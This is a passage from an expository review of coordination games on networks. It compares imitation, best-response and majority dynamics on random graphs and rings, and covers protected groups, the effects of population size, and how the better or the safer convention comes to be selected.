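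González Casado and colleagues explain the small group as a successful agent surrounded by neighbours who copied it. With 30 neighbours, the group has at least 31 members, and they expect more because the neighbours also have links to each other and to other agents who play the same action. Unequal degrees may explain the figure of 50 more directly. On an Erdős–Rényi graph, an agent with 30 matching neighbours may still lose them, since they may also see a member of the majority who has 40 links and earns nearly 40. The best-connected of 1,000 agents has about 48 links at this density. If all its neighbours play its action, nobody in the network earns more, so neither the agent nor its neighbours ever have a reason to switch. Such a group has about 49 members, and two such groups have about 98.

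This arrangement is very bad for most members of the group. In a group of 49, each member other than the central agent has about 30 neighbours but matches only the central agent and, on average, between one and two others. It earns between 2 and 3, and could earn about 28 by joining the majority. It stays because it copies the central agent, which earns 48.

Groups of this shape also survive in a different game. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* applies the same copying rule to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does better by defecting whatever its partner does. On random regular graphs of degree 8, the cooperators who survive when the payoff from defecting is high mostly form stars, each made up of one agent and its eight neighbours. On the grid, they form solid rectangles at least three agents wide. Agents update simultaneously in that study and the payoffs are different,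 so its numbers do not apply here, but in both games the survivors depend on an agent whose neighbours all share its action.

### Larger populations

Population size makes no visible difference under the replicator rule or best response. Raducha and San Miguel compared networks of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 agents and found that all three sizes reached the same level of coordination at any given degree, with the transition always at degree 4. The failures of best response at small odd degrees also stayed the same, which supports the view that they come from the local structure of regular graphs.

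Under imitation, by contrast, simulations with six population sizes from 500 to 16,000 agents show that coordination at a fixed degree gets worse as the population grows. The peak convergence time also increases and occurs at higher degrees.

Raducha and San Miguel fitted two curves to the position of the peak. One is a logarithm, which adds the same amount to the critical degree each time the population doubles, and has an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit). The other is a power law in which the critical degree grows as N^0.1, with an R² of 0.973. Under the power law, doubling the population raises the critical degree by about 7%, so 9 links for 1,000 agents becomes about 11 for 10,000 and 18 for a million.

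The logarithm fits somewhat better than the power law, but the data can hardly distinguish them. Under the power law, the critical degree rises only from about 8 to about 12 between 500 and 16,000 agents, and because degrees are whole numbers, the six points contain few distinct values. Both curves rise without limit. This would mean that no fixed number of links per agent is enough for every population size, but a fit to populations of at most 16,000 cannot prove it.

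For random regular graphs, the protected groups do prove that full agreement fails at any fixed degree. If each of N agents has k links, the expected number who start on A with only A-playing neighbours is N/2^(k+1), and the same holds for B. As N grows with k fixed, both numbers grow without limit, and the probability that the population starts with protected groups of both kinds approaches 1. With a million agents and 16 links each, this probability is about 99.9%.

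The argument also suggests why a logarithm fits well. Doubling the population doubles the expected number of protected groups, and adding one link per agent halves it. Going from 1,000 to 16,000 agents therefore has to be offset by four more links per agent to keep the probabilities in the table above the same. For example, 16,000 agents with 12 links each have the same 74% chance of starting with both kinds of protected group as 1,000 agents with 8 links each. According to the power-law fit, the measured transition rises by about three links per agent over the same range. The two increases need not match exactly, because the transition marks the first clear majorities, while protected groups only rule out complete agreement.

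The critical degree shrinks as a fraction of the population as the population grows. It is 9 links in a population of 1,000, or 0.9%, and 12 links in a population of 16,000, or less than 0.1%. The fraction goes to zero under either fitted curve, so Raducha and San Miguel infer that very large populations can coordinate with far fewer links than a complete graph has. Their evidence is stronger for when coordination begins than for when it becomes reliable. Some runs with 1,000 agents still freeze at degree 60, and the fitted curves do not describe how the degree needed for reliable agreement grows. González Casado and colleagues similarly caution that some of their own results at mean degree 30 may not hold in much larger networks.

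In many real populations, the number of links per agent depends little on the size of the population. If people in a country of 50 million were linked at random and everyone had 15 links, the country would start with about 760 protected groups for each convention. Both conventions would then stay in use, however long people went on copying their most successful neighbour.

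## Following the local majority on random networks

In the same simulations, best response needed only four links per agent to reach agreement. In the pure game, an agent with n neighbours on A and m on B earns n by playing A and m by playing B, so its best response is to join the majority of its neighbours. Physicists and probability theorists study this majority rule under other names, and they have proved results about agreement that have no counterpart for imitation.

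### The majority rule in physics and probability theory

The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet. Each atom has a spin of +1 or −1, and each link between two atoms adds −1 to the energy if their spins agree and +1 if they differ, so the total energy is twice the number of active links, minus the number of all links. At higher temperatures, spin changes often raise the energy. At temperature zero they never do, so a spin changes only if at least half of its neighbours have the opposite spin. Pournaki, Olbrich and colleagues (2022), in *Order-disorder transition in the zero-temperature Ising model on random graphs*, point out that this rule is best response in a symmetric coordination game, and that the states where the energy can fall no further are the game's Nash equilibria.

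The energy also shows why best response settles. When an agent joins a strict majority of its neighbours, the number of active links falls by at least one. A network of 1,000 agents with four links each has 2,000 links, so there can be at most 2,000 such switches. Under imitation, this number can rise, as in the earlier example with three A-players and four B-players, where the only switch raised it from one to two.

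Probability theorists study a version called majority dynamics, in which all agents update together and a tied agent keeps its action. Updating together can make agents swap actions forever, as in the example of two linked agents. Goles and Olivos proved that on every finite network, each agent eventually either settles on one action or alternates between the two. *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs* (Benjamini, Chan and colleagues, 2014) extends this theorem to many infinite networks.

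### What tied agents do

An agent with an even number of neighbours can face a tie, and best response doesn't specify what it does then. On a chain, the rule for ties determines whether the agents reach agreement. At the border between a block of A-players and a block of B-players, the two agents on either side each have one neighbour of each kind. If tied agents keep their actions, the border never moves. If they sometimes switch, each switch moves the border one place, so it wanders at random. When two borders meet, the block between them disappears, and this continues until everyone agrees. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2006), in *Zero temperature Glauber dynamics on complex networks*, note that the average time to agreement grows as N², where N is the number of agents, so a chain with ten times as many agents takes a hundred times as long to agree.

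On a square grid with four neighbours per agent, a straight border between A-players and B-players is frozen whatever tied agents do, because each agent on it matches three neighbours. A rectangular island of A-players, however, eventually vanishes. Its corner agents match two neighbours and mismatch two, so they can switch to B, which leaves the agents next to them tied as well. Whole rows can disappear in this way. The island can never grow beyond its original outline, because no B-player outside the rectangle ever has more than one A-playing neighbour.

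Stripes that run across the whole grid can survive because they have no corners. In simulations reported in *Fate of zero-temperature Ising ferromagnets* (Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner, 2001), about three in ten runs froze with two stripes, and the rest reached agreement. On a large grid, imitation reaches agreement much less often than following the majority does, because crosses of five agents make disagreement almost certain.

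### Odd and even degrees

On random regular graphs, best response sometimes failed at degrees 5, 7, 9 and 11, but not at the even degrees between them. Ties cannot occur at odd degrees, but whether this can explain the failures depends on what tied agents do. The table shows how many neighbours must match an agent to guarantee that it keeps its action.

| Degree | If tied agents stay | If tied agents may switch |
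|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 (50%) | 3 (75%) |
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 3 (60%) |
| 6 | 3 (50%) | 4 (67%) |
| 7 | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| 8 | 4 (50%) | 5 (63%) |
| 9 | 5 (56%) | 5 (56%) |

*An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* describes the case where agents keep their current action when their neighbours are evenly split. An agent with an even number of neighbours then needs the support of only half of them to keep its preferred action, so disagreement should be easier to sustain at even degrees than at odd ones. If tied agents may switch, disagreement should be harder to sustain at even degrees.

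Benjamini and colleagues proved that agents on large random regular graphs of degree 4 almost never reach unanimity if they keep their current action when their neighbours are evenly split. A closed loop of A-players prevents agreement on B, because each member always has at least two A-playing neighbours out of four and so never switches. If 1,000 agents choose their starting actions by coin toss, the network will contain on average about ten such loops with ten or fewer members, and about as many loops of B-players.

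Baek, Ha and Jeong (2011), in *Absorbing states of zero-temperature Glauber dynamics in random networks*, simulated random regular graphs of odd and even degree, with tied agents tossing a coin. Runs at odd degrees sometimes got stuck with the population split about evenly, which never happened at even degrees. They attribute the difference to "blinkers", tied agents who flip back and forth and so keep disturbing the border between the two groups.

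The simulations of Raducha and San Miguel seem to belong to the second case, because their runs at degree 4 ended in agreement, which the loops would have made practically impossible if tied agents had never switched. The failures at degrees 5 to 11 therefore probably come from the absence of ties. This is an inference, since Raducha and San Miguel attribute them to traps in regular graphs in general and do not single out ties. The absence of ties also does not explain why the failures stop after degree 11, although Baek and colleagues found on Erdős–Rényi graphs that even splits become rarer as the mean degree rises in a population of fixed size. Erdős–Rényi graphs mix agents with odd and even degrees, which would explain why the alternation disappears there.

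### Two intertwined camps

Castellano, Loreto and colleagues (2005), in *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*, examined the runs that failed to reach agreement on Erdős–Rényi graphs. In these runs, the population always split into two connected groups of about the same size, with a large share of active links between them, rather than the split one might expect, with nearly everyone on one action and a few small, tightly knit groups on the other. When the researchers ran the process many times on a single network, the same fraction of runs failed whichever network they used, so the failures were not due to unusual networks.

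In their simulations, tied agents always switched, so the final states were not strictly frozen. Some agents on the border kept changing their actions forever, but the number of active links no longer fell.

A random network can contain two such groups because the random start already creates them. With a mean degree of 7, an A-player starts with 3.5 A-playing neighbours on average, which is enough to connect almost all A-players to one another through other A-players. The same is true of the B-players. Nearly all agents start with neighbours in both groups, and each then joins the group that contains more of its neighbours.

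Castellano and Pastor-Satorras studied this process on random networks without strong differences in degree. After a short time, nearly every agent played the same action as most of its neighbours, although neither action had yet won. In some runs one action then spread to the whole network, and in others neither could spread further. Mean-field theory, a standard approximation, predicts agreement in every run because it assumes that an agent's action is independent of those of its neighbours, but neighbours' actions become correlated almost as soon as agents start updating.

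### Very large networks with a fixed mean degree

Häggström (2002), in *Zero-temperature dynamics for the ferromagnetic Ising model on random graphs*, proved that on an Erdős–Rényi graph with any fixed mean degree, the probability that best response leads to full agreement approaches zero as the population grows. This seems to contradict simulations in which four links per agent are enough to produce full agreement.

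Part of the explanation is that a few agents can prevent full agreement. Suppose an agent has three neighbours, two of whom have no other links. If the agent and those two neighbours all start with A, the agent always matches at least two of its three neighbours, and the two always match their only neighbour, so none of them ever switches. An Erdős–Rényi graph with a million agents and a mean degree of 4 contains about 190 such groups of three. About 24 of them start entirely on A and about 24 entirely on B, so full agreement is impossible. But these groups make up a tiny part of the population, and everyone else could still agree.

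With 1,000 agents, the expected number of such groups is 0.2, so a simulation will usually contain none. At a mean degree of 8, even a million agents are too few to expect one. Häggström's theorem can therefore hold for infinitely many population sizes without its effect being visible at the sizes people simulate. His lower bound on the remaining disagreement is also extremely small. In the form Castellano and colleagues give, it is less than one active link in a trillion at a mean degree of 4, and they measured far more active links in the runs that failed.

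These groups of three cannot occur in a random regular graph of degree 4, because no agent has only one link. If tied agents may switch, each member of a protected group needs at least three links to other members. A group of ten would then have at least 15 links among its members, and large random networks almost never contain small groups with that many links. Runs on these graphs can therefore end in complete agreement, as those of Raducha and San Miguel did.

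Small holdouts do not explain the even splits. Baek and colleagues found both outcomes on Erdős–Rényi graphs. Across runs, the final share of active links had one peak near zero, from runs that agreed except in some loosely attached parts of the network, and another at a much higher value, from runs that split in half. At a fixed mean degree, the fraction of split runs fell as the population grew, then rose again. This turning point came at larger populations when the mean degree was higher. Someone who simulates only small, dense networks could therefore wrongly conclude that splits disappear as the population grows.

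Pournaki and colleagues measured the effect of population size with 100,000 runs for each combination of size and mean degree. They defined the critical mean degree as the one at which the larger group's lead averages 90% of the population. Between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, the critical mean degree rose at least as fast as the natural logarithm of the population, which goes from 6.9 to 11.5. The results were similar whether tied agents always switched, switched half the time or never switched.

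Raducha and San Miguel, by contrast, found that population size has no effect on best response. But they compared only populations of 1,000 to 4,000, over which the natural logarithm of the size rises by 1.4, and they used random regular graphs, where the split does not seem to occur at even degrees. Their result is best read as applying to networks of that type and size, and it does not show that four links per agent are enough in every large population.

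### When the mean degree grows with the population

Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that on Erdős–Rényi graphs, nearly everyone ends up with the same action if the mean degree grows without limit as the population grows, however slowly. If the mean degree stays bounded, they expected the population to remain split roughly in half. They proved that unanimity has a probability of at least 40% if the mean degree is at least a constant times the square root of the population size.

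Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Sparse Random Graphs*, proved that if agents start at random and the mean degree is at least N^ε, for any fixed ε above zero, the probability that the population reaches unanimity approaches 1 as its size N grows. Earlier proofs had lowered the exponent from 1/2 to 2/5 and then to 1/3. In a population of a million, these exponents correspond to mean degrees of 1,000, 251 and 100.

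The mechanism is that a small lead grows. Suppose a million agents, with 251 neighbours each on average, choose between actions A and B by coin toss. One action, say A, typically starts with a lead of about 1,000 agents, the square root of the population. This lead is 0.1% of the population, so an average agent has 0.25 more neighbours on A than on B. Chance differences between neighbourhoods are much larger, about 16 neighbours, the square root of 251. Most agents therefore respond mainly to chance, but the lead shifts the odds by roughly 0.25/16, or 1.6%. Ignoring constant factors, A's lead grows to 1.6% in the next round.

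| Round | Approximate lead of A |
|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 |

Each round multiplies the lead by about 16. Once the lead reaches 250,000, an average agent has 63 more neighbours on A than on B, four times the difference that chance typically produces, so nearly everyone chooses A in the next round. After that, the minority shrinks each round by a factor on the order of the mean degree.

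With fewer links the lead grows more slowly. At a mean degree of 16 it would only quadruple each round and, by the same estimate, take about five rounds to cover the whole population. This is hard to prove because after one round the agents' actions are no longer independent of the network. An agent that has just switched to A did so because it had many neighbours on A, and this affects what it sees next. Earlier proofs followed the random process for at most three days, counting the start as the first. Goel and Sah group agents by their complete history of actions and track the number of links within and between these groups, which lets them follow the lead for as many rounds as needed. For a mean degree of N^0.4, as in the example, they prove unanimity within six rounds if the population is large enough.

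The theorem does not cover mean degrees that grow more slowly than every positive power of N, such as log N or (log N)². If the mean degree stays clearly below the natural logarithm of N, some agents have no links and full unanimity is impossible, but the conjecture is only about near-unanimity. The simulations of Pournaki and colleagues give some reason to doubt it in this range. If the critical degree grows at least as fast as log N, a mean degree that grows more slowly than log N would leave large populations divided. Benjamini and colleagues themselves considered it equally reasonable that agreement requires enough links to make short loops common around each agent. Populations of 100,000 are too small to show which version is right.

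Goel and Sah let all agents update at once, while the simulations of best response update one agent at a time. For one-at-a-time updating, Pournaki and colleagues cite a proof that agreement becomes certain in the limit when the mean degree grows in proportion to the population, which is a much stronger condition. The argument about growing leads suggests that fewer links should be enough in this case too, but it is not a proof.

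Nothing comparable seems to be known for imitation. *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) and *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* give conditions under which imitators stop switching, but a population can stop switching without agreeing. The growth argument does not apply directly either. Under the majority rule, each additional A-player adds one vote for A in each neighbourhood it belongs to. An imitator copies only its best-paid neighbour, whose earnings depend on agents the imitator may not be linked to. A small overall lead for A makes it somewhat more likely that this neighbour plays A, but extending the argument would require tracking how earnings and actions depend on each other from round to round. The main evidence is the simulations described above, in which the critical degree for imitation is 9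 with 1,000 agents and rises with population size.

### Triangles and opinion groups

All the random networks above have few triangles. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, counted the equilibria of coordination games on networks of 30 agents with a mean degree of 4. They varied the clustering coefficient by starting with rings and rewiring the links without changing any agent's degree. The more clustered networks had fewer equilibria. Xia and colleagues' explanation is that if two linked agents play the same action, an agent linked to both already has two neighbours playing it and is likely to play it too, so a cluster tends to end up with a single action.

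The count does not directly give the probability of agreement, because some equilibria are much easier to reach than others. It is also very sensitive to ties. In the pure game, A is the best response when more than 50% of an agent's neighbours play it. Xia and colleagues lower this threshold to 49%, 37% or 26%. Even the 49% threshold matters at degree 4, because an agent with two neighbours playing each action then strictly prefers A.

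Consider 30 agents on a ring, each with two neighbours, who play the pure game and keep their actions in a tie. Any pattern without lone dissenters is then an equilibrium, and there are 1,860,500 such patterns. If the threshold is 49% instead, every B-player on a border switches to A, and only the two states of full agreement remain. The finding about clustering therefore applies most clearly to games where one action has at least a slight advantage. It does not show that clustering helps agents choose between two equally good conventions.

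Links can also depend on actions, as when people mix mostly with those who agree with them. Dumitriu, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models*, study majority dynamics on networks whose two groups are the current A-players and the current B-players. The network is redrawn every round. Two agents are linked with probability a·log N/N if they play the same action and b·log N/N if they play different actions, where a > b > 1.

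Suppose there are 10,000 agents, a is 8 and b is 2. If 6,000 agents play A and 4,000 play B, a B-player has on average 29 neighbours who play B and only 11 who play A, so its local majority is almost always B. The two averages are equal when 80% of the population plays A. Dumitriu and colleagues prove that from about that point, everyone plays A within three rounds, with high probability. With a smaller majority, the agents still reach unanimity on A, but the number of rounds grows as a power of the population. For a 60% majority, the exponent in their formula is 0.48, which means something like 80 rounds for 10,000 agents.

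The players can still reach agreement because the links change. In each round, a few B-players happen to draw neighbours who mostly play A and switch to A, while fewer A-players switch to B. On a fixed network, a B-player with 29 neighbours playing B and 11 playing A would keep playing B until at least ten of those 29 had switched.

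## A better convention against a safer one, on rings and random networks

In the pure coordination game, all that matters is whether the population agrees. When one convention pays more and the other is safer, it also matters which one it settles on. In the general game, A is always the better convention, and B is risk-dominant when T exceeds S + 1. Most calculations below use a stag hunt with S = −0.9 and T = 0.8, where B is much safer. An A-player loses 0.9 with every partner who plays B, while a B-player earns 0.8 from every partner who plays A.

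### The mean-field prediction

Mean-field theory assumes that each agent's neighbours are a fair sample of the population, so if a share α of the population plays A, then αk of an agent's k neighbours do. Raducha and San Miguel use this assumption to predict which convention wins. An agent would earn k[α + (1 − α)S] by playing A and kαT by playing B. Since k cancels, playing A earns more if α is above S/(S + T − 1), the threshold derived earlier for a single player. In the example, the threshold is 0.9/1.1, or 82%.

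Simulations usually start with α = 1/2, the value that defines risk dominance, so the risk-dominant convention should win. That convention is A if T < S + 1 and B if T > S + 1.

Under best response, every agent who gets a turn makes the same choice. If that choice is B, the share of A-players falls as e^(−t), from 50% to 18% after one unit of time and to 2.5% after three.

For the replicator rule, the replicator equation becomes

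dα/dt = α(1 − α)[S + (1 − S − T)α],

where the bracket is the difference between the average payoffs of A and B. The share stays constant at 0, at 1 and at the mixed point α* = S/(S + T − 1). This mixed point is unstable. The bracket rises with α, so A gains players just above α* and loses them just below it. The example starts at 50%, far below its mixed point of 82%. The bracket is −0.35 there, and B takes over.

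### A border on a ring

Suppose the agents sit on a ring and each is linked to r neighbours on either side, so its degree is 2r. A long block of A-players meets a long block of B-players. The table gives the payoffs of the three agents on each side of the border in the stag hunt with S = −0.9 and T = 0.8.

| Action | A | A | A | B | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff, r = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
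| Payoff, r = 2 | 4 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

With r = 1, the B-player at the border earns 0.8 and sees an A-player earning 0.1 and a B-player earning 0, so it keeps B. The A-player at the border sees an A-player earning 2 and keeps A, so the border stays where it is.

With r = 2, the B-player at the border can see one place further into the A block. The A-player there earns 2.1, more than the B-player's 1.6, so the B-player switches to A. The border moves one place, and the next B-player faces the same comparison. The better convention spreads, even though an agent at the border would earn more by playing B.

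In general, the best-paid A-player whom the border B-player can see is r places inside the A block. It has 2r − 1 partners who play A and only one who plays B, so it earns (2r − 1) + S. The border B-player has r partners on each action and earns rT. If T lies between 0 and 1, no other B-player nearby earns more than that. The B-player therefore copies A if

(2r − 1) + S > rT, or equivalently r > (1 − S)/(2 − T).

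With r = 1 this condition reduces to T < S + 1, so A spreads only if it is risk-dominant. The condition is much weaker for larger r. In the stag hunt square, where S is above −1 and T is below 1, the right-hand side is always below 2, so four neighbours are enough for A to advance in every such stag hunt.

The border cannot move the other way while the A block is long. An A-player with only A-playing neighbours earns 2r, and nobody can earn more, because a B-player earns at most 2rT. In the pure game both strategies had such a protected group, but here only A does, because a B-player deep inside its own block earns 0.

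Under best response, the border moves in the opposite direction. An agent at the border has r neighbours playing each action, so it faces the same choice as it would with a partner who picks an action by tossing a coin. It therefore chooses B whenever B is risk-dominant, whatever r is.

### The last B-players

In the example with r = 2, A does not quite take over the ring. As a block of B-players shrinks from both ends, those remaining have more A-playing partners to profit from. When two are left, each earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, while the best-paid A-player either can see earns 2.1, so both keep playing B. A single B-player surrounded by A-players would also keep playing B, since it earns 3.2.

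These pockets disappear if agents have enough links. A lone B-player earns 2rT, while its A-playing neighbours each earn (2r − 1) + S. In the example, the A-players earn more once r reaches 5, where they get 8.1 and the B-player gets 8.0. So with ten or more neighbours per agent, a block of A-players that meets only a long block of B-players takes over completely.

### The theorem of Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer

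A border calculation assumes that a long block of A-players already exists. In *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006) let such blocks arise through mistakes. Their agents sit on a ring with r neighbours on each side, use unconditional imitation and all reconsider simultaneously every period. With a small probability, an agent departs from the imitation rule. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer study where the population spends its time in the long run as this probability goes to zero. This approach is treated more fully under learning with rare mistakes.

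Weidenholzer (2010) reports in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that if agents interact only with their two nearest neighbours, the risk-dominant convention is always the long-run outcome. For larger neighbourhoods, the payoff-dominant convention is the unique long-run outcome if r is at least 1/(2 − (α + β)) and the population is large enough. Here α and β are the risk-dominant action's payoffs against itself and against the other action, scaled so that the payoff-dominant action earns 1 against itself and 0 against the risk-dominant action. In terms of S and T, this threshold is (1 − S)/(2 − T), the same as in the border calculation.

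The proof compares how many mistakes it takes to move the population in each direction. Suppose everyone plays B and 2r agents in a row switch to A by mistake. The two in the middle each have 2r − 1 partners on A, so the B-players on either side copy them and the block grows. Moving the population from B to A therefore takes at most 2r mistakes. Moving it from A to B requires breaking up every stretch of 2r A-players with at least one mistake each, so it takes at least N/(2r) mistakes. A is harder to leave than to reach if N/(2r) exceeds 2r, or N > 4r². For r = 2 this means more than 16 agents, and for r = 10 more than 400.

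The threshold holds for T of at least 0, although Weidenholzer states it without this limit. When T is negative, B-players do worst next to A-players, so the highest-earning B-player that players at the border can observe is inside the B block and earns 0. The condition for A to advance is then (2r − 1) + S > 0.

When T is high, the count can also fail to prove that the population spends nearly all its time in full agreement on A. The count assumes that a population of A-players returns to full agreement after a few mistakes. But with S = −0.9, T = 0.8 and r = 2, an agent who plays B by mistake earns 3.2 and has no better-paid neighbour to copy, so it keeps B until another mistake occurs. One mistake is then enough to end full agreement on A.

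*Imitation and Local Interactions* (2021) works out the long-run outcomes for negative T, again on a ring with simultaneous moves and rare mistakes, and with B risk-dominant. A is the unique long-run outcome if (2r − 1) + S is positive and the population exceeds 2r(2r + 1), and B is if (2r − 1) + S is below T. If (2r − 1) + S lies between T and 0, either convention or both can last, depending on the payoffs. For T = −1 and S = −2.5, the long-run outcome is B with two neighbours, and A with four neighbours and more than 20 agents.

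The result for two neighbours also depends on what agents copy. In *Imitation, local interaction, and coordination*, Chen, Chow and Wu (2013) also give each agent two neighbours, but agents imitate the action with the highest average payoff. The payoff-dominant convention then survives in the long run with positive probability, and for some payoffs the two conventions coexist.

### Playing with more agents and seeing more agents

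On a ring, a larger r changes two things at once. Each agent plays with more partners, and it also sees the payoffs of agents further away. These can be separated. Let agents play with r neighbours on each side but see only m, where m is at most r. The best-paid A-player in sight of the border now earns r(1 + S) + (m − 1)(1 − S), and with T between 0 and 1, A advances if

(m − 1)(1 − S) > r(T − S − 1).

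If B is risk-dominant, the right-hand side is positive and grows with r. Having more partners therefore hurts A, while seeing further helps it. When m and r rise together, each step adds 1 − S to the left-hand side and T − S − 1 to the right. The left-hand increase is always larger, by 2 − T, so the net effect favours A.

If agents see even one place further than they play, the B-player at the border sees an A-player whose partners all play A, and who therefore earns the maximum of 2r. A then advances for any r. In the example with r = 1, the border would unfreeze because the B-player would see someone earning 2 instead of 0.1. Weidenholzer describes a later theorem by the same two economists that relies on this effect.

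Simulations support the direction of both effects. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million simulations on rings of 20 to 60 agents, with mistakes in 1% to 10% of decisions. They drew the number of partners and the range of vision separately and at random. Having more partners made full coordination on the better convention less likely, and a wider range of vision made it more likely. Tie-breaking and the order of moves had little effect.

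The main finding seems to contradict the 2006 theorem, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise as showing that a larger radius favours risk dominance, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply in most of their runs because their rings are too small for the neighbourhoods they try. Their payoffs correspond to S = −2.33 and T = −0.67, for which *Imitation and Local Interactions* guarantees A with r = 2 if there are more than 20 agents, with r = 3 if there are more than 42, and with r = 4 only if there are more than 72. They draw r from 1 up to about half the population, and the ring approaches a complete graph as r grows.

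The 2006 condition is stricter than necessary. *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (2020) reports more than 100,000 simulations of the ring, in which the better convention often prevailed in populations too small to meet that condition. Its success rate declined gradually as the population fell further below the limit.

A ring therefore favours A most when each agent has several neighbours but they make up only a small part of the population. The abstract of the 2006 paper gives a similar condition, that interactions be neither global nor limited to the immediate neighbours.

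### Random regular graphs

Raducha and San Miguel simulated the general game on random regular graphs in the same way as the pure game, with agents making no mistakes. They varied S from −3 to 0 and T from −2 to 1 in populations of 1,000, with 8, 32, 128 or 999 links per agent, and repeated each case 100 times. For 8 links per agent, they also simulated populations of 10,000.

Under the replicator rule and best response, the winner changes from A to B at the line T = S + 1, as the mean-field calculation predicts. This holds at every degree and for both population sizes.

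Under unconditional imitation, A also wins in part of the region where B is risk-dominant. That part is largest at degree 8 and shrinks as the degree rises. At degree 999 the graph is complete, and the boundary is again the line T = S + 1.

They measured the shift more closely for T = −1, because much earlier work uses an equivalent game. In that game, agreement on A gives each player 2 and agreement on B gives each player 1. When an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player gets −b and the B-player gets 0. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives T = −1 and S = −b − 1. B is risk-dominant when S is below −2, or equivalently when b is above 1.

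Under the replicator rule and best response, the winner changes at S = −2. Under imitation it changes at a lower threshold, S_c, whose absolute value falls with the degree k as k^(−0.17), up to a degree of about 250. Within that range, quadrupling the degree moves S_c about 21% closer to zero. The fit has an R² above 0.99, and populations of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 follow the same curve. Beyond degree 250 the curves separate, because each population reaches S = −2 only when its graph is complete.

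S_c is still no higher than −2 at degree 250, so the fitted curve gives a value of −3.6 or lower at degree 8. At S = −3.6, A is an agent's best response only if at least 64% of its partners play A, yet imitators who start evenly split end up on A at about this value. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with the same mean degree, the transition between conventions is more gradual and happens at a value of S slightly closer to −2.

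The outcome in these simulations is much more predictable than in the pure game. At T = −1 and degree 8, the runs for a given S all end with nearly the same coordination rate, and the differences between them shrink as the population grows.

Under the replicator rule, the time to settle peaks where the winner changes from A to B, whereas in the pure game it peaked where disorder gave way to agreement. Under imitation, the peak at the change of winner appears only for positive T. Under best response, it is sharp at degree 8, barely visible at degree 32 and absent at higher degrees.

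### Why sparse random networks favour the better convention

Raducha and San Miguel attribute the advantage of A to local effects combined with the imitation rule, but they do not give a mechanism. A probably benefits in part because imitators look at the highest payoff around them instead of the average. An additional A-playing partner is worth 1 − S to an A-player and only T to a B-player, so luck in partners makes a bigger difference to A-players. The luckiest A-players can therefore earn more than the luckiest B-players, even though B-players earn more on average.

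In a stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, B is again risk-dominant. If A and B are scattered at random, the average payoffs and the chance that an agent's best-paid neighbour plays A are roughly as follows.

| Degree | Average payoff of A-players | Average payoff of B-players | Best-paid neighbour plays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | about half the time |
| 32 | 5.6 | 10.4 | about half the time |
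| 128 | 22.4 | 41.6 | about 10% |
| Complete graph | – | – | never |

The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the degree, while the spread due to luck grows only with its square root. As the degree rises, this hardly matters at first, because an agent with more neighbours also has more chances to see an unusually lucky A-player. At high enough degrees, the gap between the averages outweighs the effect of luck.

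A also has an advantage after the first moves. When a B-playing neighbour copies an A-player, that A-player's payoff rises by 1 − S, or 1.65 in this game. When an A-playing neighbour copies a B-player, that B-player's payoff falls by 0.65 because it loses a partner it was profiting from. Being copied therefore makes successful A-players more attractive to imitate and successful B-players less so. This may be why A can win even when the first round is close to even. The table describes only the start and does not predict where the boundary lies.

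### Why extra links have opposite effects

The reversal appears in the game with T = −1 and S = −2.5. On a long ring, B wins with two neighbours per agent and A wins with four. On a random regular graph, A wins with eight neighbours per agent and B wins when every agent is linked to every other. Raducha and San Miguel note this contrast with the ring and attribute it to the more complex structure of random networks. They do not show which feature of that structure is responsible, but the calculations above suggest two reasons.

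One factor is how densely the A-players are linked to each other. Suppose an agent and its k neighbours play A, everyone else plays B, and S = −0.9. On a ring, these k + 1 agents sit in a row and share most of their partners. The B-player at the border copies an A-player who has only one partner on B and earns 2.1 when k = 4 and 6.1 when k = 8. On a random network, the k neighbours are seldom linked to each other. Each has one partner on A, the agent in the middle, and k − 1 partners on B, so it earns 1 + (k − 1)S. That is −1.7 when k = 4 and −5.3 when k = 8, so the B-players linked to it have no reason to copy it.

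So the same number of A-players can start a takeover on a ring but fail to do so on a random network, and adding links widens the difference. Boyer and Jonard (2010), in *Imitation and Efficient Contagion*, reach a compatible result for coordination games on infinite regular networks. They find that whether efficient behaviour spreads by imitation from a finite group depends mainly on the cohesion of the group that has adopted it.

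The other reason is that the studies make different assumptions. The theorem for rings assumes that agents sometimes make mistakes, and it covers a long enough time for 2r mistakes to occur side by side. In the simulations on random networks, agents make no mistakes, and the outcome depends on the coin tosses that set their starting choices. If a ring of 1,000 agents started the same way, the expected number of protected groups of A-players would fall from 31 for r = 2 to 0.008 for r = 8. Without mistakes, a large neighbourhood could therefore hurt A on a ring too, because there might be no protected group from which A could spread. Only simulations that start both networks the same way could show how much of the reversal each reason explains.

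### Degrees below 8 and the comparison with grids

On random regular graphs with fewer than eight links per agent, Raducha and San Miguel observed either coordination on A or no coordination, but never coordination on B. The protected groups may explain this. At degree 4, practically every run with 1,000 agents starts with some of these groups playing A, so B cannot take over completely, however safe it is. A may still fail to spread from these groups, which would leave the population divided.

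At degree 8, about 86% of runs start with at least one such group. These runs also cannot reach full agreement on B, but a single surviving group has nine members, less than 1% of the population. On a diagram of coordination rates, a run with one surviving group looks almost the same as one where everyone plays B.

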